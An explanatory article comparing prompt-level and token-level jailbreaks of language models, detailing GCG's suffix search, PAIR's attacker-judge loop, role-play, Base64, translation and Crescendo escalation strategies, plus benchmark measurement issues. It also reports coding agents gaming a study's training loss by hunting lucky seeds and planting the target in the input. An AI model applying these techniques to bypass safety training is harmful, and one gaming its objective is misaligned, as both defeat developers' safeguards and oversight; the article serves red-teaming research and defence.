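# Prompt-level and token-level jailbreaks of large language models: how they differ and what each reveals in a stress test

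## The two kinds of jailbreak and the terms needed to compare them

A jailbreak is an input that makes a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Since 2023, researchers have commonly sorted jailbreaks into two kinds. A prompt-level jailbreak works through the meaning of readable text, such as a story whose hero explains something the model would not explain if asked directly. A token-level jailbreak is a string of symbols found by a computer search, and it often looks like noise. Developers and outside testers use both kinds to find out how a model fails before attackers do.

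### Tokens, prompts and refusals

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Software splits the prompt, the text a user sends, into tokens. The model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and the system picks one, appends it and repeats the process until the response ends. Each run of the model over an input is called a forward pass. The model accepts any sequence of tokens as input, including sequences no person would write, and token-level attacks depend on this.

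Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and to decline certain requests. The training to decline requests is called safety training, and a reply that declines is a refusal. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the term "restricted behaviors" for whatever a model has learned to avoid through safety training, such as aiding a crime or leaking personal information. In its definition of a jailbreak attack, the attacker takes a prompt $P$ that asks for a restricted behaviour, modifies it, and submits the new prompt $P'$ to try to get an on-topic answer to $P$. One example of $P$ asks which tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. The paper contrasts this kind of attack with most earlier work on adversarial inputs, where the attacker wants the model to make an error. A jailbreaker wants the model to do something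 it is still able to do after safety training.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds the condition that a jailbreak comes from the system's primary user, who types it in directly. This distinguishes it from indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model later processes for someone else. Rababah, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, complain that writers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, although a jailbreak is meant to get around the model's safety training and an injection is meant to override the instructions of the application around it.

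### What counts as success

The model under attack is the target model, and whoever or whatever decides that an attack has worked is the judge. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, put the attacker's problem into one line, which fits jailbreaks of either kind:

$$\text{find } P \ \text{ such that } \ \mathrm{JUDGE}(P,R)=1, \quad \text{where } R \sim q_T(P)$$

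Here $P$ is the prompt, $R$ is a response the target model $T$ generates from it, and JUDGE returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule such as a list of refusal phrases, or another model.

The choice of judge can considerably change the measured jailbreak rate. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts, who labelled 100 pairs of prompts and responses, about half of them jailbreaks. The language model GPT-4 agreed with the vote in 88% of cases but wrongly marked 16% of the non-jailbreaks as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, an open-source classifier, wrongly marked only 7% of the non-jailbreaks but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. The researchers still chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount and because others could then reproduce the results. If exactly half the responses in a set were jailbreaks,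 these error rates would give a count of about 30% with Llama Guard and about 55% with GPT-4.

Human judges would not settle the matter either, because researchers disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from an industry and academic consortium, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers. They attribute this partly to the lack of a standard definition of success. Some studies count any response that does not explicitly refuse, others require a substantive attempt at an answer, and others require a response that fulfils the harmful purpose. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer, regardless of accuracy. Maple and colleagues rate each response on two scales, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives usable help. A response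 that condemns the act and then supplies instructions still scores high for help.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a response that the judge counts as a success. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, attacked a version of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, with 50 harmful requests from a standard set and report success on 14 of them, a rate of 28%. The rate depends on the number of attempts allowed per request, which varies a lot. Chao and colleagues allowed their own method up to 90 prompts per request and counted a success if any of them worked. For human-written jailbreaks, they took ten popular templates and reported the average rate of a template. They present the two percentages side by side, but counting a success if any of the ten templates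 worked would have given a rate at least as high as that average, and probably higher.

A success rate also needs a baseline, because models sometimes comply with the plain request. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models (models whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download), first unmodified and then in jailbreak form. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so reporting only the second figure would overstate the effect of the attacks. In three of the five larger models, unsafe responses became rarer under attack. Maple and colleagues do not know why. The possible reasons they list include genuine robustness, failure to understand the altered prompt, evaluator errors, and refusals triggered because the prompt looked like a jailbreak.

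### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would shift the probability of a chosen output. The attacker can then use the gradients to guide a search for inputs that make that output more likely. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies. NIST recognises gray-box cases in between and points out that even query access varies, since some services return token probabilities along with the text and some let the user adjust how the model samples its reply.

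Token-level attacks usually start from white-box access, but not always. NIST describes searches over tokens that work without gradients, either by random trial or by using a second model as a stand-in. An attacker can also build a string on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one it was found on.

The meaning of "query" also depends on access, and the literature uses the word in two senses. A target call is one prompt that the attacker sends to the target model and the target answers. Attackers with the weights on their own hardware can run thousands of forward passes without contacting an outside service. Chao and colleagues' figure of about 256,000 queries per request for a token-level attack comes from 500 rounds of search with 512 candidate strings in each, all run on a local copy of the model. In their own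 method, a query is a prompt that the target answers in full. To compare local and remote work on one scale, researchers count FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers; a TFLOP is a trillion of them.

### Where the distinction comes from

Chao and colleagues introduced "prompt-level" and "token-level" as a pair of terms in a paper from October 2023. By their account, prompt-level jailbreaks are meaningful prompts that resemble social engineering, the practice of manipulating people into doing things. These worked, but they required creativity, hand-collected data and tailored human feedback. Token-level jailbreaks optimise the set of tokens that the target receives. These also worked, and needed no human ingenuity for each new request, but they took hundreds of thousands of queries and produced strings that people often could not interpret.

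Their main example of a token-level attack was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues had published that July. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and uses gradients to optimise an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens added after the request.

Chao and colleagues concluded that the field needed "realistic stress tests" free of both sets of drawbacks. A stress test is a deliberate attempt to make a model fail in order to learn how it fails and how easily. It can be static, where the tester replays existing attacks, or adaptive, where the attacker adjusts to the model or defence being tested. Chao and colleagues did not define "realistic", and the drawbacks they listed are practical concerns for a tester about labour, queries and readability. An attack could avoid all of these drawbacks and still look nothing like what a criminal would type.

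Chao and colleagues also used the distinction to motivate their own method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which they presented as a prompt-level jailbreak that needs no human labour. In PAIR, one language model, the attacker model, writes a prompt, receives the target's response and the judge's score for it, and tries again.

### Two questions behind one pair of labels

That description of PAIR would contradict itself if a prompt-level jailbreak had to involve human labour. It makes sense if we separate two distinctions that the labels combine. The first is whether the attacker searches through meanings or token sequences, and the second is whether a person or a machine does the searching. In mid-2023 the two tended to coincide, since people wrote the readable attacks and algorithms produced the garbled ones, but all four combinations exist.

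| What the search runs over | A person searches | A machine searches |
|---|---|---|
| Meanings, in readable text | DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a role-play prompt that users shared online | PAIR, in which an attacker model writes and rewrites prompts |
| Token sequences | Base64, an encoding that a person picks to disguise the request | GCG, which optimises an adversarial suffix |

PAIR is prompt-level, like DAN, because each candidate prompt is ordinary language that has to persuade or mislead the model through its meaning. It is also automatic, like GCG, because no person writes the candidates.

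Base64 fits its box least well. It is a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 would follow harmful requests written this way. The encoding keeps the request's meaning but changes its tokens completely, so the attack works on the token sequence. But it involves no optimisation, which is central to Chao and colleagues' idea of a token-level jailbreak. In that stricter sense, only the GCG box is token-level. Even then, the text doesn't have to be gibberish, because an attacker can add a readability constraint to the search, as NIST notes.

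Later classifications divide attacks by one question or the other, so the same attack can fall into different groups. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), much like PAIR, uses language models to write, assess and refine readable prompts automatically. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) divides attacks into human-written and optimisation-based ones, and lists TAP with GCG in the second group. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) divides them into "prompt crafting" and "token optimizing", and groups TAP with the hand-written prompts. NIST has separate groups for optimisation-based, manual and model-based attacks. PAIR fits easily into the model-based group, but Base64 and DAN are both classed as manual.

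Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, call PAIR token-level, although its inventors, Chao and colleagues, call it prompt-level. They argue that automated attacks leave similar detectable traces, namely a compact adversarial passage and statistically odd text. The usual measure of oddness is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts each token of a text poorly from the ones before. This description fits GCG, but it fits PAIR poorly, judging by Chao and colleagues' measurements on Vicuna, an open model from 2023. A perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. On this evidence, PAIR belongs with the readable attacks, whether a person or a program writes them.

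The cleanest solution is to keep the questions apart, as *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) does by treating automated construction separately from the seven families into which it sorts jailbreaks by mechanism. Even so, in October 2026 Najmuldeen and Mousavi still sorted jailbreaks into token-level and prompt-level attacks, although they corrected the division by stating that prompt-level attacks may come from people or from language models. Maple and colleagues, writing the same month, also describe their benchmark as "prompt-level", but they include encodings and seem to mean only that the attacker controls nothing but the prompt. It helps to check which attacks a new paper includes under either label.

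We can compare the two kinds by turning the complaints of 2023 into questions about each attack in the table. How much human labour does it take, and must that labour be repeated for every new request or model? How many calls to the target model does it need, and how much computing on the attacker's machines? Can a person or an automatic filter tell what the resulting prompt is for by reading it? Does the attack still work on a model it was not made for? Does it resemble anything that someone intent on misuse would do?

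## How a token-level attack is found

In GCG, the standard token-level attack, a program searches for an adversarial suffix by replacing its tokens one by one to make a single number as small as possible. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built the method almost entirely from existing techniques, but the combination worked where earlier automatic searches had mostly failed.

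### Aiming at the first words of the answer

To search for a good suffix, a program must be able to score each one it tries. The natural score would be the probability that the model writes out a harmful answer, but Zou and colleagues saw problems with this. The attacker would have to choose one answer in advance, even though many others would serve and the model may be far more likely to produce some of them. A suffix tuned to one answer would also be of little use for other requests. They therefore scored only how likely the model was to begin its response by agreeing to help and restating the request, as in "Sure, here is how to" followed by the task.

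Let $x_{1:n}$ be the tokens of the whole prompt, including the suffix, and let $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$ be the $H$ tokens of the desired opening. The number to minimise, called the loss, is the negative log probability of that opening:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\,(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\,(x^\star_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^\star_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

The loss is zero if the model is certain to begin this way, about 0.7 if the chance is one in two, and about 4.6 if it is one in a hundred.

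The opening matters because a model bases each new token on everything before it, including its own words. Zou and colleagues found that a few agreeing tokens put the model into a kind of "mode" in which it supplies what it would otherwise have refused. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) offers a likely reason. Safety training seems to change token probabilities mainly near the start of a response. After an agreeing opening, the model predicts much the same text as it would have before safety training, and models of that time had little ability to recover from a bad start.

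The target phrase restates the request because a search aimed only at the word "Sure" could succeed with a suffix that makes the model ignore the request and tell a joke instead.

### From 640,000 swaps to one

Text is hard to optimise because tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot adjust a word slightly in the way they could adjust the brightness of a pixel. Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens, and their two main targets, the open 2023 models Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens. That allows about $10^{90}$ different suffixes. Even if the program changes only one token at a time, there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible swaps at every step, and testing each one would take a forward pass.

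GCG uses the gradient to rule out most of these swaps without testing them. The model represents each token in its vocabulary as a vector of numbers called an embedding. We can write the choice of token at one position as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 entries with a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for every other token. The one-hot vectors for a real prompt contain only ones and zeros, but the model's arithmetic also works on fractions, so we can calculate how the loss would change if the entry for another token rose slightly above zero.

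Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, spell out what this calculation estimates. If the token at position $i$ has embedding $e_i$ and a candidate token $v$ has embedding $e_v$, the predicted change in the loss from swapping them is

$$\mathcal{L}(e_v) - \mathcal{L}(e_i) \;\approx\; \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top}\,(e_v - e_i)$$

A backward pass computes the gradient $\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$ by tracing the loss back through the model to its input. One pass gives the gradients for all 20 positions, and multiplying these gradients by the embedding table gives all 640,000 estimates.

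The estimates are rough, because a gradient describes tiny changes and a swap is a jump. Xu and colleagues point out a further weakness. The formula mixes how well a candidate's direction matches the gradient with how far away the candidate lies, so a distant token in a poor direction can outrank a closer one in a better direction. GCG therefore uses the estimates only to draw up a shortlist. One step goes as follows:

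1. The program computes the gradient once and estimates the effect of all 640,000 swaps.
2. At each of the 20 positions it keeps the 256 tokens with the best estimates, which leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. It picks 512 of these at random. Each gives a new suffix that differs from the current one by a single token.
4. It runs the model on all 512 and computes the exact loss of each.
5. It adopts the suffix with the lowest loss and starts again from there.

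The last step makes the method greedy because the program keeps the best candidate in the batch and drops the rest. Over 500 steps, testing the batches takes the 256,000 forward passes that Chao and colleagues counted as queries. Testing every swap at every step would have taken 320 million. Each batch covers only a tenth of the shortlist, so a step will often miss the best swap, but it has roughly a two-in-three chance of including at least one of the ten best.

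### Why AutoPrompt did worse

The shortlist and the exact test both come from *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which had no connection to jailbreaks. Its aim was to find out what language models know without training them further. It turned tasks into fill-in-the-blank sentences and searched for extra "trigger" tokens that made the right word most likely. The language model RoBERTa judged whether film reviews were positive with 85.2% accuracy using a hand-written prompt and 91.4% using the automatic one, although the automatic prompt's trigger words made no sense as English.

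AutoPrompt settles on one position before each step and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG draws its batch from all positions at once. Zou and colleagues ran both with the same suffix length, batch size and number of steps, and so with the same number of forward passes. These are the success rates they report:

| Task | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model output an exact harmful string | Vicuna-7B | 25% | 88% |
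| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3% | 57% |
| Make it attempt one harmful request, with a suffix made for that request | Vicuna-7B | 95% | 99% |
| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45% | 56% |
| Make it attempt 100 new requests, with one suffix made on 25 others | Vicuna-7B | 98% | 98% |
| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 84% |

The exact-string task tests the search most directly, because the model must reproduce a set text, 16 tokens long on average, word for word. Two other methods, which search over continuous vectors and convert the result back into tokens, scored zero on it. The better search made little difference for ordinary requests to Vicuna, because almost any optimised suffix worked on that model.

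Zou and colleagues call the effect of this one design choice surprisingly large. A possible reason is that the shortlist for a single position holds only 256 swaps, so a batch of 512 uses up the good candidates and includes poor ones, while better swaps may be available at the other 19 positions. If no swap at the chosen position is an improvement, the whole step is wasted.

### One suffix for many requests

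A suffix made for one request costs a full search each time. Zou and colleagues also looked for universal suffixes, which work on requests the search never used. Their program adds up the losses for several requests, each with its own agreeing opening, and looks for swaps that lower the total. It begins with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all those before it, which gave better results than starting with all of them. They trained one suffix per model on 25 requests and then tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them for Vicuna-7B and 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. (The same program can add up losses over several models, in the hope that the suffix will transfer to others.)

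The universal suffix did better on Llama-2-7B-Chat than suffixes made for single requests, which succeeded 56% of the time. This may be because a suffix that must work for 25 requests cannot depend on quirks of one target phrase.

Even suffixes made for a single request often work on other requests. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) analyses more than 1,000 of them on Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Most succeeded on over 2% of the harmful requests tested, and the strongest on 20% to 60%. Many of the suffixes also helped the attack succeed when the researchers wrote the agreeing opening into the model's response themselves. The search had rewarded the suffixes only for producing that opening, so they must also affect the model in some other way.

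### A low loss without a harmful answer

The loss measures only how likely the opening is, but a jailbreak also needs a harmful answer after it. One reason a suffix's loss may not predict whether it works is that the loss adds up the negative log probabilities of the opening's tokens. Suppose that, for a ten-token opening, suffix A gives each token a probability of 0.73, while suffix B gives the first token 0.05 and the other nine 0.99. Both have a loss of about 3.1. If the model always picks the likeliest token, suffix A produces the whole opening, but suffix B probably produces a refusal from the first word.

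Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found this pattern in real searches, where suffixes with a low overall loss failed because the first token still had a high one. *Don't Say No* (2024) reports the same problem, and in its tests the suffix with the lowest loss was not the one with the highest success rate. GCG normally returns only the suffix with the lowest loss, so it discards others that work. When Liao and Sun tried every candidate from the search on 30 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, success rose from 20% to 77%, with an average of more than 12,000 working suffixes for each request that they broke. This count is generous, since one success among a vast number of attempts is enough, but it shows that the standard attack had discarded most of the working suffixes it found. Liao and Sun then trained a language model on the working suffixes. It could write 200 new ones for any request in about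 four seconds, and at least one of the 200 succeeded for 99 of 100 test requests.

An attack often fails even when the model produces the opening the attacker wanted. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran 800 GCG attacks on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 and labelled the responses by hand. They counted an attack as a success only if the answer was complete, on topic and realistic, which ruled out responses such as gardening advice for a request about planting a bomb. By that standard, about 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama 2 mostly refused outright. Gemma 2 rarely refused, but it usually began as the attacker wanted and then stopped short or gave a useless answer.

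In the same experiment, refusals became rarer as the loss fell, but useless answers became more common, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then wrote the target opening into the response themselves, which is equivalent to a perfect search with a loss of zero, but success was not much higher. They concluded that the main obstacle was not the search and that the target was wrong. One problem was that Llama 3 typically begins with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When they replaced the standard phrase with openings chosen for each model, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 16% to 70%, and to 80% when the search covered the whole prompt instead of a suffix. They add that none of the responses contained materially harmful information beyond what is already on the internet.

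Other researchers have changed the objective in similar ways. *Guiding not Forcing* (2025) relaxes the requirement that the response open with exact words, and reports that attack success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 31.5% to 85.2%. Xu and colleagues add a penalty for refusals that follow the opening, and then another for harmless continuations. They report 100% success on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 54% for plain GCG. But an optimiser can exploit loopholes in a new objective. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes a search that tried to make a list of standard refusals unlikely, which led Llama 2 to refuse in the style of Shakespeare instead.

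These results make a low GCG score weak evidence that a model is safe. Llama 3 resisted most attacks with one target phrase but usually failed with another. A high score can also mislead if it is based only on the opening of the response. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) finds that this method greatly overstates success compared with having GPT-4o assess the meaning of the response. It also finds that GCG succeeds less often on larger models, which its authors attribute to a harder optimisation problem.

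### Doing without the gradient

GCG needs white-box access only to compute the gradient, which it uses only to build the shortlist. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a small learned predictor that estimates the gradient from the model's internal state during a forward pass. This saves computation but still requires white-box access.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) describes RAILS, an attack that doesn't use the gradient. RAILS makes random token swaps and keeps the one with the lowest loss, so it needs only the probabilities that the model assigns to output tokens. With 250,000 evaluations each on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the basic version of RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, a difference well within the margin of error. Success rose to about 80% when RAILS also kept varied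 candidates from the whole search and used a classifier to check which ones drew harmful responses. On this model, checking the actual responses helped far more than using the gradient.

RAILS is still not a true black-box attack, because many services return only text.

### Where to put the tokens and how widely to search

GCG's original design put the adversarial tokens at the end of the prompt and used the whole search budget on one long run. Papers from 2026 question both choices. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran the same optimisation with the tokens placed before the request and found that the better position depended on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B the prefix succeeded more often (60% against 45%), while on Mistral-7B the suffix did (94% against 71%). They also tried each finished string in both places and counted a success if either worked, which raised the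 prefix attack's success rate on Vicuna from 83% to 99%. Part of that gain may come from having two attempts.

*SlotGCG* (2026) spreads adversarial tokens throughout the request. It places a test token in every gap, scores how vulnerable the model appears to be at each one, distributes the adversarial tokens according to those scores, and then optimises them in the usual way. A tester who tries only suffixes could miss a weakness that this search would find.

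Breadth of search seems to matter even more. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) split the usual 500 steps into ten separate runs of 30 steps each, then continued the four most promising for 50 steps more. They also changed how the program chooses between candidates. It now considers how many training requests have a low loss and how high the loss is on the hardest ones, instead of the average loss over all of them. Together the changes raised GCG's success on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 43.7% to 78.7% and took less time. Using the new criteria only to choose the final suffix gave 65.2%, so much of the improvement comes from better selection at the end. This fits Liao and Sun's finding two years earlier that the search was already producing better suffixes than the one it returned.

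### Optimisers written by AI agents

By 2026 researchers had published more than 30 optimisers that could be used in place of GCG. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) tested in *Claudini* whether AI agents could write better ones. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent on a computing cluster, the code and results of the earlier methods and told it to minimise the average loss on a set of training targets. The agent repeatedly read the results so far, proposed a new optimiser, programmed it and ran it. It wrote only programs that search for jailbreaks, not the jailbreaks themselves. All methods had the same suffix length and compute budget, and the final tests used targets that the agent had not seen.

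Careful tuning can make any method look better, so Panfilov and colleagues also tuned 25 of the earlier methods with Optuna, a standard program for choosing settings, using 100 trials for each.

Their first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On held-out queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best agent-written optimiser got the model to label harmful queries as safe 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. The March version of the paper reported 40%, compared with at most 10% for earlier methods. To get a harmful answer, an attacker would also have to jailbreak the model that the classifier protects.

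In a separate experiment, the agents worked on random sequences of tokens. These have no meaning to exploit, so an optimiser can only do well by searching better. The agents developed their programs for this on older and smaller models. Panfilov and colleagues then used the programs against Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers had trained it to ignore instructions planted in untrusted text. The task was to make the model output a fixed word instead of following its user's instruction, so this tested prompt injection, not jailbreaking. The best programs by Claude and by Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded every time, and one by GPT-5.5 succeeded 92% of the time. The best earlier method reached 82% after tuning.

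The agents depended heavily on the work they started from. Their best loss on the random-token task was 0.12 when they started from the full library of methods and 2.12 when they started from GCG alone. The 2.12 result still beat the strongest earlier method with its original settings (3.78), but not the same method after tuning (1.70). Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new algorithms. The agents mostly combined existing ideas and adjusted settings, although some of their tricks for escaping dead ends were new.

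Claude and GPT-5.5 also cheated. When Claude could no longer find real improvements against the safeguard model, it began searching for lucky random seeds and starting each search from the previous best suffix. This greatly reduced the training loss but did not improve results on held-out queries. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that the input was longer than the target, so it could place the target in the starting input. The researchers told it to stop and left that program out of the main comparison.

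The project also compared the older methods on equal terms, which is rare. On random targets, averaged over five models, GCG had a loss of 4.43 and AutoPrompt 9.24, which agrees with the ranking from 2023. Only seven of the other 32 entries beat GCG with their published settings. RAILS, which had matched GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, came far behind at 13.01. The gradient may therefore matter little when the target is a fairly natural phrase for the model and a great deal when it is not. Panfilov and colleagues caution that they removed jailbreak-specific features from several methods, so a poor rank here does not mean a method is poor at jailbreaking.

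All the programs the agents wrote need gradients from the target model, so they work directly only on models whose weights the attacker has. Panfilov and colleagues propose a new minimum standard for developers who have the weights, under which a defence must survive attacks of this kind before anyone believes a claim that it is robust.

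## How a prompt-level attack is made, by people and by models

A prompt-level attack needs only a chat window. People wrote the first ones by trial and error and shared those that worked. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to write them.

For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed dozens of people who attack language models by hand. The paper describes this activity as non-malicious, limit-seeking and highly dependent on team effort. People with criminal aims are unlikely to volunteer for such interviews, so the findings describe testers and hobbyists.

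### The main strategies

Most hand-written jailbreaks use one or more of a few strategies. In role-play, the user asks the model to speak as a character who would answer the request, as in the DAN prompt. An appeal to authority presents the request as coming from someone entitled to an answer, and a logical appeal argues that answering is reasonable. Reframing changes the apparent purpose of the request, for example by presenting it as part of a novel, a history lesson or a hypothetical case. Some prompts keep the request unchanged and set rules for the reply, such as how it must begin. Gradual escalation spreads the request over several messages.

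Popular prompts are long because they combine several of these. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, measured three of the most popular templates from a jailbreak-sharing website. The three templates averaged about 677 tokens, and the shortest averaged 383. The harmful questions averaged 15 tokens, so a question with a 20-token GCG suffix would be about 35 tokens long. Chu and colleagues attribute the templates' length to role-play instructions, repeated statements of purpose and rules about the format of the answer.

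Three templates are a small sample, but jailbreak prompts were also long in a broader one. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, found that jailbreak prompts people had shared online averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. The jailbreaks often grew longer when OpenAI updated ChatGPT, perhaps because users added new instructions as old ones stopped working. But Chu and colleagues found that the prompts from PAIR, another prompt-level attack, were relatively short, since PAIR doesn't start from one of these templates.

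Fixed templates also go out of date. In Chu and colleagues' tests, the three templates succeeded on 89% to 99% of questions with Vicuna, but on at most 2% with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two small open models from 2024. Without a template, both Llama models answered 39% of the same questions, partly because the set covers areas such as political activity, where models often answer. The templates therefore made them refuse more often, probably because the models had learned to recognise the templates or something about their style. A low score for old templates is poor evidence that a model would resist a new prompt built on the same idea.

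### Two proposed causes

Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023 that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses in safety training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt that makes refusing conflict with the first two aims. In the clearest example, the attacker asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful, agreeing phrase. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has produced the phrase, a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation. A prompt-level attacker can ask for such an opening directly, whereas GCG has to search for tokens that produce it.

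Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. Asking the model to open its answer with an agreeing phrase worked on 7 requests, while asking for a plain greeting instead worked on only 2. Forbidding the usual language of refusal worked on 8, and reversing those rules worked on none. These numbers are small, but both changes made the attack work less often, as the theory predicts.

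Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers a far broader range of text than safety training. A model may therefore understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Base64 is the clearest example. GPT-3.5 usually could not understand encoded requests and so was safe from them, while the more capable GPT-4 could read them and sometimes complied. The same thing can happen with readable text, for example when the user hides a request among many unrelated ones, asks for an article in the style of a particular website, or translates the request into a less common language. In Chu and colleagues' tests, translating the questions into Zulu succeeded 79% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 76% on GPT-4, but no more than 21% on six other models, which presumably understood Zulu less well.

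The two causes overlap in practice. Role-play may work because the model is following an instruction to stay in character, because its safety training contained little fiction, or for both reasons. The theory is more useful for inventing attacks than for classifying them, which is how Wei and colleagues used it. Their best attack told the model to open by agreeing, forbade refusals, restricted style and format, and used Base64 encoding. It succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3, far more than any of its parts alone.

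The results for Claude v1.3 also show the limits of training against one strategy. Evidence suggested that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed. The model even refused a harmless question in that format. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks tested worked. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that techniques a model can resist one at a time may succeed together because its safety training did not cover the combination.

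Wei and colleagues called their confirmation indirect because they could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for particular failures are not sufficiently understood.

### Escalation over several messages

Gradual escalation is the hardest strategy to see in any single prompt. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) describe a version called Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker begins with an innocent question related to the goal, then repeatedly asks the model to build on its own answers. The attacker's messages make little or no direct reference to the goal. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, in which someone who agrees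 to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that, by the end of a Crescendo conversation, the internal states that accompany a model's harmful answer are closer to those for benign text than to those for harmful text. When the researchers gave the model only the last message, the states formed a separate group. The model may continue to treat the whole exchange as harmless because no message contains an obvious sign of harm. This would be a case of mismatched generalisation if safety training has mostly taught the model to recognise requests whose purpose is stated.

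*SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways to pursue a goal over multiple turns: escalating a dialogue, changing strategy while the goal stays fixed, exploring several conversations that share information, and splitting the goal into pieces for separate sessions. If the attacker splits the goal, a monitor that checks one session at a time has access to only part of it. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that how the attacker organises the goal matters more than adding context or queries.

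Comparisons of published methods still depend heavily on each method's budget. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five multi-turn attacks with the same limits on turns, retries and strategies, and some lost much of their advantage. When they swapped parts between the attacks, the component that writes the prompts accounted for most of the variation in success. Repeated random attempts at one fixed strategy sometimes did about as well as inventing new strategies for each request. So a new attack may score higher only because it makes more attempts, and its elaborate planning may add little.

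### An attacker model in a loop

PAIR automates the trial and error that people had done by hand. Chao and colleagues set it up as a conversation between an attacker model and a target model, with a judge in between:

1. The attacker model receives instructions that contain the harmful request and a general strategy, and it writes a candidate prompt.
2. The target model answers the prompt. It sees only this prompt and has no record of earlier attempts.
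3. The judge reads the prompt and the answer and decides whether they amount to a jailbreak.
4. If they do, the program stops. If not, it adds the prompt, the answer and the score to the attacker model's conversation, and the attacker model tries again.

The attacker model also writes out brief reasoning about how each attempt improves on the previous one, which lets a person follow why the prompt changed. Like GCG, PAIR proposes a candidate, scores it and uses the score to propose another. But GCG receives a number for each candidate, while PAIR's attacker model can also use the reason given in a refusal to revise the prompt.

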